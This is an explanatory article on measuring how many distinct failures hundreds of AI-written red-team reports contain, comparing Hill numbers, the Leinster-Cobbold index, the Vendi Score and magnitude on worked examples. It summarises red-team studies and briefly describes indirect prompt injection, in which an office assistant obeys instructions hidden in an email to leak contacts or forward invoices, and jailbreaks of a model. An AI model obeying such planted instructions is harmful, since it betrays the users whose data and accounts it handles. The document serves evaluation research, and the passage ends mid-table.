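# Counting distinct failures in AI-written red-team reports with similarity-sensitive diversity weights

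## What is counted when one AI model writes hundreds of red-team reports?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, usually on its developer's behalf, to find its failures before someone hostile does. Red teamers probe an AI model, or an agent that uses a model to read files and operate tools, for unsafe answers and security holes. People once did nearly all of this by hand. Now one AI model can invent the attacks, send them to the target and score the replies, while software turns each result into a written report with evidence and a severity rating. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an assessment at the security company Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks in about three hours.

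A model that writes hundreds of reports can easily describe one fault many times. Suppose an AI office assistant obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. In one test it leaks an address book, in another it forwards an invoice, and in a third it deletes a meeting. The red-team model writes three reports with different titles and consequences. If one change to how the assistant treats email text would stop all three failures, the developer has one fault to fix.

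A *report* is an AI model's written account of a failure it claims to have found. A *distinct failure* is a root cause that needs its own fix, however many reports describe it. *Near-duplicates* are reports that differ in wording or detail but describe the same distinct failure.

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, apply a similar test to security reports. In the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, they ask for a separate message about each affected part of the kernel, even when the issues look alike. They may accept a joint message if the same people maintain the parts and expect to repair them with one commit (a recorded change to the code). The test is harder to apply to a language model because the fix is often more training, which may correct several weaknesses at once or only part of one.

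Nobody wants to compare hundreds of reports pair by pair, so developers automate the comparison. One way is to use text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

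The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It reflects how similar the wording and subject are, but the formula does not account for causes.

The other common tool is a language-model judge, which reads the material and assesses, for example, whether two reports describe the same fault or whether an attack succeeded. A judge can reason about causes, but Dheekonda and colleagues warn that it can also hallucinate, overrate severity and misclassify results. In their case study, the same model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

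### The Linux kernel's security list in 2026

The clearest public record of the problem comes from ordinary software. Linux kernel developers run a private mailing list for security bugs, and Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, described its traffic in a comment that Willison (2026) republished in April. Two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year, that rose to perhaps ten a week, and Tarreau attributed the entire increase to "AI slop" (worthless machine-written reports). From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Tarreau said the list also began to receive duplicates every day, which had never happened before, because two people would find the same bug with the same tool or slightly different ones.

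By these figures, the volume rose at least tenfold in about two years. False reports accounted for the growth to ten a week, but the growth in 2026 consisted mostly of true reports, some of them duplicates. Tarreau did not say what share were duplicates, so the comment does not show how many distinct bugs were reported in 2026.

Other maintainers saw the same pattern. In April the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported that different groups were sending in the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH, 2026). In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer suggested that this happens because a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question.

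In *Linux 7.1-rc4*, a release announcement dated 17 May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds (2026) called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". He said maintainers were spending their time forwarding messages or pointing out that someone had fixed the bug weeks before. He added that the list's privacy made the problem worse because reporters could not see each other's reports.

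That last point also applies to a single model that writes hundreds of reports. Each new session cannot see what earlier sessions filed unless the surrounding software passes those results along. The same model also writes every report, whereas the kernel's reporters were at least different people with their own prompts and habits. One model would probably produce more duplicates than the kernel team saw, though the kernel figures cannot be used to estimate how many more.

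The Linux kernel project has since changed its rules to account for duplicate reports. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must now treat it as public because, according to the kernel documentation, the security team has seen several researchers find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". Pogorelec (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, that the developers had revised the guide again for Linux 7.4. A day later, Rudra (2026) explained in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that secrecy only delays the fix because AI finds the same bugs so quickly.

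Duplicate reports cost money because someone has to read each one before recognising it as a duplicate. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, put the work at hours to days per issue. Better reports take longer to assess, and the fix is usually quick. The talk also quoted an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour of an engineer's time each would cost $128,000. If half were near-duplicates, a reliable way to spot them would save about $64,000. A careless method would save the same amount but would also discard real faults.

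### How red-team studies count

The Dreadnode assessment shows how much a headline number can differ from the number of distinct failures. The researchers tested Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, using 68 goals, each a harmful or biased output that the model should refuse to produce. Their software pursued these goals with three attack strategies and five ways of presenting the request, one of which left the wording unchanged. They reported 674 attacks, 573 findings and an attack success rate of 85%.

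Dheekonda and colleagues define findings as "discrete, reviewable records that each represent a specific vulnerability or safety failure". Yet the outcomes they list under that heading are 401 jailbreaks (full compliance with the harmful request), 20 partial compliances and 253 refusals, which add up to 674, the number of attacks. Only the severity ratings add up to 573. The two breakdowns are fully consistent if a finding is any attack that the judge scored 0.3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The split of the refusals in the table below is inferred from the totals.

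| Judge's score | Outcomes | Severity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 401 jailbreaks + 20 partial = 421 | 232 critical + 141 high + 48 medium = 421 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 152 refusals | 152 low |
| Below 0.3 | 101 refusals | no finding |
| Total | 674 attacks | 573 findings |

On this reading, the target refused in 152 of the 573 findings. The 85% success rate includes these refusals, since it is 573 divided by 674. If only full and partial compliance counted, the rate would be 62%. Dheekonda and colleagues also write that over a third of findings were critical, but their 34.4% is a share of attacks, and the share of findings is 40%.

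Even the stricter figure of 421 is a count of successful attacks. The software made about ten attacks per goal, and requests in their original wording succeeded 80% of the time. If the target complies with a plain request, it will probably also comply with several disguised versions of it, and each success is recorded as another finding. Counting each goal as one possible failure would give at most 68. The count would be far lower for someone who thinks the target has a general weakness for role-play, whatever the subject, since both persona-based disguises succeeded every time. The definition of a finding does not determine which count is right, because it does not require two findings to have different causes.

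In *ASPIRE* (October 2026), He, Mitra and colleagues test AI agents for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will later read, such as a calendar entry. They warn that a high success rate may come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly, so they also count "unique vulnerabilities". Each is a distinct combination of consequence, injection method and environment (the place where the attacker plants the text) with at least one successful test. Their best configuration found 96.

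Their own experiments support the warning. ASPIRE uses two AI "experts": one explores new kinds of attack, and the other verifies and extends those that look promising. With only the first expert, 40.0% of tests succeeded and the system found 81 combinations. With only the second, 45.5% succeeded but the system found just 24. Ranking by success rate would therefore favor the second expert, even though it found less than a third as many kinds of failure.

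He and colleagues then measure how evenly the confirmed vulnerabilities spread over a fixed list of $K$ categories. If a share $p_k$ of them falls in category $k$, the two indices are

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},\qquad D=1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

The left-hand index is normalized Shannon entropy, which runs from 0, when everything falls in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. It is sensitive to rare categories. The right-hand index, Gini-Simpson, is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories, so it depends mostly on the most common categories. For example, twelve vulnerabilities spread evenly across four categories have a normalized entropy of 1 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.75. If nine are in one category and each of the other three has one, the values fall to about 0.60 and 0.42.

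ASPIRE's indices show a difference between attacker models that success rates would miss. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, the consequences had an entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 (with a correction for small samples). With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the values were 0.593 and 0.475, because its successes clustered on fewer kinds of harm. The variety of injection methods hardly differed between models, with entropies from 0.765 to 0.794.

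Neither index gives the number of failures, however. Twelve vulnerabilities spread evenly over four categories have the same entropy as 96 spread evenly over the same four. Both indices also treat any two categories as wholly different and any two items in one category as identical. The count of combinations is also all-or-nothing. A false payment notice in an email and the same notice in an attachment count as two unique vulnerabilities, even if the agent obeys both for the same reason. ASPIRE's reports attribute failures to causes, and one cause that He and colleagues name, confusion between source material and instructions, could plausibly explain many of the 96. A single combination could also hide two separate faults.

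A similarity-sensitive index uses how similar the reports are to each other instead of sorting them into fixed categories. The result is an effective number, which is how many equally common and completely dissimilar reports would give the same diversity.

### Three questions behind one number

People can read a raw count of reports as the answer to three different questions: how many distinct failures the model has found, how much independent evidence supports each one, and how many failures remain unfound. Suppose a model writes 200 reports, of which 150 describe one fault, 49 describe another and one describes a third. If all the reports are true, the model has found three distinct failures, but the other two questions are still open.

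Near-duplicate reports don't add to the number of failures, but they can add to the evidence. When two groups working separately with different tools report the same kernel bug, each report partly confirms the other. A hundred and fifty reports from one model are much weaker evidence than 150 independent checks, because the model may repeat the same mistake. In his talk, Stenberg described a report about curl in which the faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was invented and the crash never happened; more copies from the same model would not have made it true. The lone report in the example might be the best supported of the 200 if it comes with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault on demand. The kernel's maintainers require one for every security bug, and ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only when fixed rules verify that the harmful action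 took place.

A rising share of repeats may mean that undiscovered bugs are running out, or that everyone's tools keep searching the same places. Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting kernel bugs faster than programmers were writing them, and he hoped that the flood was clearing a long backlog (quoted in March by rgmoore, 2026, in *Significant raise of reports*, a reply on the Linux news site LWN). If so, duplicates should become more common as the backlog shrinks. But ASPIRE's exploiting expert, working alone, stopped at 24 combinations, and a developer could not have told from that count that the two experts together would reach 96.

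## How does a similarity-sensitive index turn reports into an effective number?

Ecologists have a similar counting problem. In a plain species count, a beetle seen once counts as much as one seen ten thousand times, and six kinds of barnacle count as much as six very different animals. The Hill numbers, which Mark Hill introduced in 1973, account for how common each species is. The Leinster-Cobbold index, from 2012, also accounts for how alike the species are. Both give an effective number, and the Leinster-Cobbold index works just as well on reports as on species.

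### Hill numbers

The entropy and Gini-Simpson indices in the ASPIRE study do not rise in proportion to diversity. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Almost anyone would call the second twice as diverse, but its Shannon entropy (with base-2 logarithms) is 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the first. Entropy measures uncertainty, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a randomly drawn species. The Gini-Simpson index is even harder to interpret when diversity is high, since it rises only from 0.98 to 0.99 when the number of equally common species doubles from 50 to 100.

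Jost proposes converting each index into an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same index value. With natural logarithms, $D$ equally common species have an entropy of $\ln D$, so an entropy of $H$ converts to $e^H$. Their Gini-Simpson index is $1-1/D$, so an index of $G$ converts to $1/(1-G)$.

In ASPIRE's results, two attacker models have Gini-Simpson indices of 0.736 and 0.475, so one looks about 50% more diverse than the other. Converting the indices to effective numbers gives about 3.8 and 1.9 kinds of harm, a twofold difference.

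Both conversions are special cases of one formula. If species $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the community, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum covers the species that are present. At order 0 every term is 1, so the formula simply counts species. It is undefined at exactly $q=1$, but it approaches $e^H$ there. Order 2 gives $1/\sum p_i^2$, which is the converted Gini-Simpson index. As $q$ grows without limit, the formula approaches 1 divided by the largest share, and every species except the most common drops out. Jost notes that orders below 1 favor rare species and orders above 1 favor common ones, while order 1 weights each species exactly by its frequency.

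In the earlier example of twelve vulnerabilities, nine are in one category and one is in each of three others. The Hill number is 4 at order 0, about 2.3 at order 1, 1.7 at order 2 and 1.3 at order infinity. If the twelve were spread evenly across the four categories, it would be 4 at every order.

The gap is far larger in an example from Leinster (2020), a book also titled *Entropy and diversity*, which applies the formula to the great apes. There are eight species, but humans make up 99.99% of the individuals, so the Hill number is 8 at order 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly any other order. Both answers are correct, and which one is useful depends on the purpose. Someone trying to save the Tapanuli orangutan, which has about 800 individuals left, needs the count of 8, but the value near 1 is enough for guessing the species of a randomly chosen ape.

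Hill numbers also satisfy replication: if several communities have the same size and the same diversity but share no species, the diversity of the whole is the sum of theirs. Entropy does not, as the example of eight and sixteen species shows. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), which concerns how many parts of the genome influence a trait, cites a theorem from Leinster's book that only the Hill numbers satisfy replication and five other conditions. It also shows that softmax polygenicity, a recently proposed alternative, fails replication because its value less than doubles when two matching sets with uneven contributions are combined.

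For red-team reports, though, Hill numbers are of little use by themselves. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which develops an alternative family of similarity-based counts for machine learning, points out that Hill numbers assume known abundances and ignore similarity. If each of 100 reports counts as its own species, the Hill number is 100 at every order, however many are near-duplicates. If someone first sorts the reports by cause, the Hill number of order 0 is the number of distinct failures, but the sorting is the hard part.

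### Adding similarity

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, add a table of likenesses to the formula. Their similarity matrix $Z$ has a row and a column for each species. The entry $Z_{ij}$ runs from 0, when species $i$ and $j$ have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical, and every species has a similarity of 1 to itself. The *ordinariness* of species $i$ is

$$(Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j .$$

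The ordinariness of species $i$ is the average similarity between one of its members and an individual drawn at random from the whole community. An abundant species is always ordinary, but a rare one can be too. In Leinster's example, a thorny bush seems more ordinary the more thorny bushes the region contains, even if its own species is rare.

The reciprocal, $1/(Zp)_i$, measures how special a species is. The Leinster-Cobbold index averages this specialness over all the individuals in the community, and the order $q$ sets the kind of average:

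$$D_q^Z=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The formulas for the usual four orders are simpler.

| Order | Formula | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sum_i p_i/(Zp)_i$ | Each species adds between 0 and 1, and unusual species add most |
| 1 | $\prod_i (Zp)_i^{-p_i}$ | Each species counts in proportion to its abundance |
| 2 | $1/\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j$ | The average similarity of two randomly drawn individuals |
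| Infinity | $1/\max_i (Zp)_i$ | Only the most ordinary species |

These four usually give a good idea of the whole curve, because diversity tends to drop steeply between orders 0 and 1 and level off soon after order 2. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) uses the same four orders to judge how well a program has sorted data into clusters. The paper computes the diversity of each cluster and splits the most diverse one further.

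If all the similarities between different species are 0, ordinariness reduces to $p_i$ and the index becomes the Hill number. Using a Hill number therefore still means choosing a similarity matrix, one in which different species have nothing in common.

Users of the index choose how to measure similarity. They can compare genes, body shape or ecological role, and *How to partition diversity* (2014) explains that the result is then an effective number of distinct sequences, functional groups or whatever else the similarities describe. Leinster and Cobbold show how this choice can decide the result with the example of strains of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium*. Any two strains look almost identical across the whole genome, so diversity measured that way is very low, but they differ much more in the part that determines how the immune system recognizes them. A developer can similarly compare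 whole reports or only the causes they describe.

A similarity score such as 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, so Leinster suggests checking it against a simple case. Two equally common species with similarity $z$ have a diversity of $2/(1+z)$ at every order. Scoring two reports at 0.5 therefore counts them as 1.33 separate reports, and scoring them at 0.9 counts them as 1.05. Someone who can judge how many separate reports the pair should count as, $d$, can calculate the score as $z=2/d-1$.

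The proofs don't require $Z$ to be symmetric either, which is convenient if a language-model judge scores the same two reports differently when their order is reversed.

### What similarity does to real counts

Leinster and Cobbold use counts of six butterfly species from an Ecuadorian rainforest, with 196 butterflies from the canopy and 82 from the understorey. Three of the species belong to the genus *Memphis*. Lacking better information, they give two different species a similarity of 0.5 if they share a genus and 0 if they don't. They admit that the 0.5 is arbitrary. The table gives the effective numbers calculated from the published counts.

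| | Similarity ignored | Similarity included |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy, order 0 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Understorey, order 0 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Canopy, order 2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Understorey, order 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

At order 2 the ranking flips. Leinster and Cobbold explain that *Memphis* makes up 72% of the butterflies in the canopy and 41% in the understorey, so the canopy's effective number falls more once the index counts *Memphis* species as partly alike. The reason for the understorey's lead at high orders is not settled, and the effective number alone cannot identify it. Chen and Grinfeld (2022), in *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold diversity index*, split the index into factors for the number of species, the balance between them and their dissimilarity. They attribute the lead to better balance among the understorey's common species, while van Dam's earlier method of splitting the index attributes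 it to greater dissimilarity.

Researchers have also begun to apply the index to the output of AI models. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked several OpenAI image generators for a picture of Vienna, 30 times each. They recorded the main landmark in each picture and the first landmark in any prompt that a model had rewritten before drawing. They scored the similarity of two landmarks as $1/(1+\text{links})$, where "links" is the number of links between them in the public database Wikidata. The highest Hill number for any model was 6, but the highest similarity-sensitive value was below 3.5. At higher orders, accounting for similarity also changed the top-ranked model from DALL·E 2, the oldest, to GPT Image 1.5, the newest.

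Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are much less diverse than the Hill numbers suggest, but part of that drop comes from their scoring method. Every pair of landmarks, even unrelated ones, had a similarity of at least 0.20. This background similarity alone reduces the effective number of six equally common landmarks from 6 to $6/(1+5\times0.2)=3.0$.

### What Leinster and Cobbold prove

Leinster and Cobbold prove nine properties that hold at every order. The most important one for duplicates is that merging identical species, or splitting one species into several identical ones, leaves the diversity unchanged.

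The reason is simple. Suppose a species with share $p_a$ is really two identical species with shares $p_b$ and $p_c$, where $p_b+p_c=p_a$. Any other species $i$ has the same similarity to both, so their joint contribution to its ordinariness is

$$Z_{ib}\,p_b+Z_{ic}\,p_c=Z_{ia}(p_b+p_c)=Z_{ia}\,p_a ,$$

exactly as before the split. The two new species also have the same ordinariness as the old one, so their two terms in the index add up to the single term they replace.

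The index changes smoothly as similarities change, so it can handle near-duplicates that are not quite identical. Leinster and Cobbold imagine three wholly dissimilar species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and suppose that new genetic evidence splits the last into two equal halves. If the halves count as wholly dissimilar, diversity jumps from 3 to 4 at order 0 and from 1.67 to 3.33 at infinity. If they have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 3.05 and 1.75. The index therefore depends much less than an ordinary count on where someone draws the line between two nearly identical species or failures.

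Several other properties carry over to reports directly:

- The index is a true effective number, and no set of $S$ types can score above $S$ or below 1.
- Raising any similarity can never raise the diversity. A scoring method that finds more likeness between reports will therefore produce a lower count or leave it where it was, whether or not the likeness reflects a shared cause.
- If a set divides into groups with no similarity between them, the diversity of the whole depends only on the size and diversity of each group. Replication is the special case in which all the groups match in both.

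The remaining properties are minor. Reordering the species does not change the effective number, and neither does adding a species with no members.

All of this assumes a fully counted community. Leinster and Cobbold deliberately leave aside how to estimate diversity from a sample, so the index applies only to the reports in hand, not to failures that nobody has reported.

### From species to reports

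The index does not require reports to be sorted into species. Microbiologists often cannot say where one species ends and another begins, but Leinster and Cobbold note that the index needs only a similarity for each pair of samples. Each report can therefore be its own type, so with $n$ reports, every $p_i$ is $1/n$. By the identical-species property, treating identical reports as separate types does not change the result, so sixty identical reports that each make up 1% of the set give the same result as one type that makes up 60%.

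The ordinariness of a report is now its average similarity to all the reports in the set, itself included:

$$(Zp)_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j Z_{ij} .$$

In the formula for order 0, the two factors of $1/n$ cancel:

$$D_0^Z=\sum_i\frac{1/n}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j Z_{ij}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sum_j Z_{ij}} .$$

Each term on the right is a report's *neighbour-discounted weight*, which is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the reports, including itself. A report unlike any other has a sum of 1 and a weight of 1. Five identical reports each have a sum of 5 and a weight of 0.2, so together they count as one.

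Near-duplicates count for slightly more. In a group of $m$ reports that all have similarity $s$ to each other and 0 to everything else, each sum is $1+(m-1)s$, and the group's total weight is

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)s} .$$

As the number of reports of one failure grows, their effective number approaches $1/s$, where $s$ is the similarity between the reports. With a similarity of 0.95, a thousand such reports count as no more than 1.053.

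The other orders use the same sums but average them differently. At every finite order, the effective number is $n$ divided by an average of the $n$ similarity sums. Order 2 uses the arithmetic mean, order 1 the geometric mean, and order 0 the harmonic mean, which small sums lower sharply. At order infinity, the largest sum replaces the average.

### A worked example with 100 reports

Suppose a red-team model writes 100 reports describing 12 distinct failures. Sixty reports describe failure A and 30 describe failure B, with a similarity of 0.95 between any two reports of the same failure. Eight more each describe a different failure. The last two describe two further failures, but in the same terms as the A reports, so they have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and to every A report. All other pairs of reports have a similarity of 0.

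The similarities add up to $1+59\times0.95+2\times0.9=58.85$ for each A report, $1+29\times0.95=28.55$ for each B report, and $1+0.9+60\times0.9=55.9$ for each of the last two reports.

| Reports | Distinct failures | Similarity sum | Weight of each | Weight of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on A | 1 | 58.85 | 0.017 | 1.02 |
| 30 on B | 1 | 28.55 | 0.035 | 1.05 |
| 8 unlike any other | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
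| 2 in A's wording | 2 | 55.9 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Total | 12 | | | 10.1 |

The index does very well on the first 98 reports. It reduces 90 near-duplicates to a combined weight of 2.07 and keeps all eight unusual reports. But it gives almost no weight to the last two, which describe distinct failures. Together they weigh 0.036, about as much as a single report on B. If the similarity matrix had given each of them a similarity of 0 to every other report, the total would have been 12.1.

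The effective number of 10.1 is too low, and making the similarity scores stricter does little to correct it. Leinster and Cobbold suggest computing similarities from distances $d_{ij}$ with $Z_{ij}=e^{-ud_{ij}}$, where a larger $u$ makes the same distance count for more. Doubling $u$ squares every similarity, so 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.9 becomes 0.81, but the effective number rises only to 10.2. Multiplying $u$ by ten gives 11.3, which is closer to 12, but mostly because failures A and B now count as about 1.6 each. The two hidden failures still have a combined weight of only 0.09.

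### Why order 0 comes closest to "how many"

The same 100 reports give very different effective numbers at other orders. The last column of the table shows the Hill numbers when the reports are sorted perfectly into their 12 failures.

| Order | Average of the similarity sums | Effective number | With perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 (harmonic) | 10.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 34.2 (geometric) | 2.9 | 3.1 |
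| 2 | 45.1 (arithmetic) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Infinity | 58.85 (largest) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At orders 1 and above, better similarity scores would hardly help. Even someone who knew the cause of every report would get 3.1, 2.2 and 1.7, because these orders measure how much a few failures dominate the reports. Failures A and B account for 90 of the 100 reports, so two or three is a reasonable answer by that measure, but it is useless to a developer who has 12 things to fix.

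Repetition shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a model writes ten reports on ten unrelated failures, and the effective number is 10 at every order. The model then repeats one of them, word for word, 90 more times. At order 0 the 91 copies weigh $1/91$ each and add up to 1, so the effective number stays at 10. At order 2 it falls to

$$\frac{1}{0.91^2+9\times0.01^2}\approx1.2 .$$

The model has found as many distinct failures as before, but its order-2 effective number has fallen by almost nine-tenths. A red-team model could raise its order-2 score just by writing fewer reports about the failure it reports most often.

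The formula for separate groups explains why order 0 escapes this. When a set divides into groups with no similarity between them, and group $k$ has relative size $w_k$ and diversity $d_k$, the diversity of the whole is

$$\Big(\sum_k w_k^{\,q}\,d_k^{\,1-q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

At $q=0$ the batch sizes drop out of the formula, leaving the sum of the $d_k$. A developer can therefore add the order-0 results for two unrelated products, even if one produced 20 reports and the other 2,000. At other orders, the larger batch can dominate the combined result.

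The higher orders are still useful. In the 100-report example, the order-2 value of 2.2 means that two reports drawn at random (with replacement) have an average similarity of 0.45, so a team can use it to judge roughly how repetitive its reading will be. Order 2 also takes fewer comparisons to estimate, because a random sample of pairs is enough. Leinster and Cobbold give a similar shortcut for higher whole-number orders. Order 0 needs the similarity sum of every report, and computing those sums exactly takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 reports. That is trivial with embeddings but could be expensive with a language-model judge.

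Leinster warns that a scientist who is free to choose the order might, consciously or not, pick the measure that best supports the desired conclusion. The choice often matters. In data on marine animals from 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, the more diverse site depended on the order in at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the index against the order $q$, a graph known as a diversity profile, instead of reporting one value. For red-team reports, it seems sensible to fix order 0 in advance as the count and show the other orders beside it. A steep drop, such as the one from 10.1 to 2.9, shows that a few failures account for most of the reports.

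Order 0 does not ignore repetition completely, however. It held steady at 10 because the repeated report had nothing in common with the other nine. When similarities lie between 0 and 1, extra copies of one report also drag down its neighbors. In the 100-report example, the two failures in A's wording have a combined weight of

$$\frac{2}{1.9+0.9N},$$

where $N$ is the number of reports on A. With one report on A they weigh 0.71 together. With ten they weigh 0.18, and with sixty, 0.036. The two reports have not changed at all, and the model has learned nothing new about A. It has only written about A more often.

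## Do other rules for discounting near-duplicates give the same count?

The rules give the same count for exact copies and for wholly unrelated reports, but they often disagree on cases in between. Most of them start from the same similarity matrix as the Leinster-Cobbold index but combine its entries differently. The counts differ most for reports that are nearly identical and for reports that partly resemble several others.

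### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of how varied a dataset or a model's output is. It divides the similarity matrix $Z$ by the number of reports $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

We can picture each report as an arrow, with similar reports pointing in similar directions. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions, and the shares add up to 1. If all the reports are identical, one direction has a share of 1 and the score is 1. If no two reports have anything in common, each direction has a share of $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

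The score exists only if $Z$ has no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always meet this condition, but a language-model judge's ratings may not. Suppose a judge rates the similarity of reports A and B at 0.9, B and C at 0.9, and A and C at 0. One eigenvalue of $Z$ is then about −0.27, which has no real logarithm. The Leinster-Cobbold index does not require nonnegative eigenvalues.

Friedman and Dieng object that the Leinster-Cobbold index ignores correlations between features. Suppose two reports have a similarity of 0.5 if they share an entry point, plus 0.5 if they share a consequence. In one set of four reports, two describe a data leak through email and two describe a false payment through a calendar entry. In another set of four, each report covers a different combination of these entry points and consequences. The Leinster-Cobbold index is 2 for both sets at every order, while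 the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second. If each combination needs its own fix, the correct counts are 2 and 4, so the Vendi Score is closer. If the fix depends only on the entry point, the correct count is 2 for both sets.

Near-duplicates inflate the Vendi Score more. The thousand reports with a similarity of 0.95 that counted as 1.05 under the order-0 formula have a Vendi Score of 1.7, and a million such reports would score 2.4. Each report differs slightly from the rest in its own direction, and the entropy from these differences grows as reports are added.

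*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends the score to other orders by replacing the species' shares in the Hill-number formula with the eigenvalues. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because the original score (order 1) can miss rare items. In one test, order 1 gave a score of about 3 for a set with four classes, one of them very rare. The table applies these orders to the earlier example of 100 reports on 12 distinct failures.

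| Order | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi | With perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 76 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

At order 0, the Vendi Score counts every direction with a share above zero, so a report that differs at all in wording counts in full. The recommended orders reduce this problem but don't remove it. They suit collections of exact copies, which have no small differences to count. If a red-team model reworded its findings, the count would be several times too high.

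### Magnitude

Magnitude also gives each report a weight and adds the weights up, but it finds all the weights at once. They must satisfy $Zw=1$, which means that for every report $i$,

$$\sum_j Z_{ij}\,w_j=1 .$$

Solow and Polasky introduced this measure for biodiversity in 1994, and mathematicians later developed it under the name magnitude. The neighbour-discounted weights satisfy a similar-looking condition, $w_i\sum_j Z_{ij}=1$. They count every neighbour in full, whereas magnitude counts each neighbour only by its own weight. Under magnitude, a neighbour that is one of sixty near-duplicates therefore takes little weight away from other reports.

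For a separate group of $m$ reports in which every pair has similarity $s$, the magnitude and the order-0 total both equal $m/(1+(m-1)s)$. Emmerich, Pereverdieva and Deutz (2026) derive the magnitude in *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard*.

The totals also agree for the 100 reports, at 10.1, but the individual weights differ. The two failures written up in failure A's wording get a weight of 0.018 each under the order-0 rule and 0.27 each under magnitude. If a team read the reports from highest weight to lowest, these two would come ninth and tenth under magnitude, after the eight unusual reports. Under the order-0 rule they would come 39th and 40th, after all thirty reports on failure B as well. Magnitude clearly gives the better reading order here, though not a better count.

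In *Practical applications of metric space magnitude and weighting vectors*, Bunch, Dickinson and colleagues (2020) found that points near the edge of a cluster tend to have larger weights than points inside it, and they used the weights to detect outliers. They also point out that some weights can be negative, and that nobody knows what, if anything, the sign means.

### A report that resembles three others

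Negative weights can make magnitude badly miscount failures. Suppose three reports have nothing in common, so every rule counts them as 3. A fourth report has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. It might describe an attack that chains the three known failures together, which leaves the number of distinct failures at three, or it might describe a fourth failure in wording borrowed from the other reports.

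Under the order-0 rule, each of the first three reports now has a similarity sum of 1.5 and a weight of 0.67. The bridging report has a sum of 2.5 and a weight of 0.4. The total falls from 3 to 2.4. This is wrong on either reading, because a new report cannot make a known failure disappear.

Magnitude rises from 3 to 4. The weights are 2, 2, 2 and −2, which satisfy the condition because $2+0.5\times(-2)=1$ for each of the first three reports and $3\times0.5\times2-2=1$ for the bridging report. The total is correct if the bridging report describes a new failure, but that report has a weight of −2.

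A formula for adding one report, which follows from the matrix identities in Bunch and colleagues' paper, explains the rise. If the new report has similarities $b$ to the existing reports, and those have weights $w$, the magnitude grows by

$$\frac{\big(1-\sum_j b_j w_j\big)^2}{1-b^{\top}Z^{-1}b} .$$

The sum in the numerator measures how well the existing reports cover the new one. If the sum is exactly 1, the new report adds nothing. Here the sum is 1.5, so the report is more than covered, but the numerator squares the difference from 1, so the report adds as much as it would if the sum were 0.5. The numerator and denominator are both 0.25, so the increase is 1.

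The Vendi Score rises too, but only to 3.2. The eigenvalues of $Z/4$ are 0.25, 0.25, 0.467 and 0.033. The table shows how the total changes as the bridging report becomes more like the other three.

| Similarity to each of the three | Order 0 | Vendi Score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
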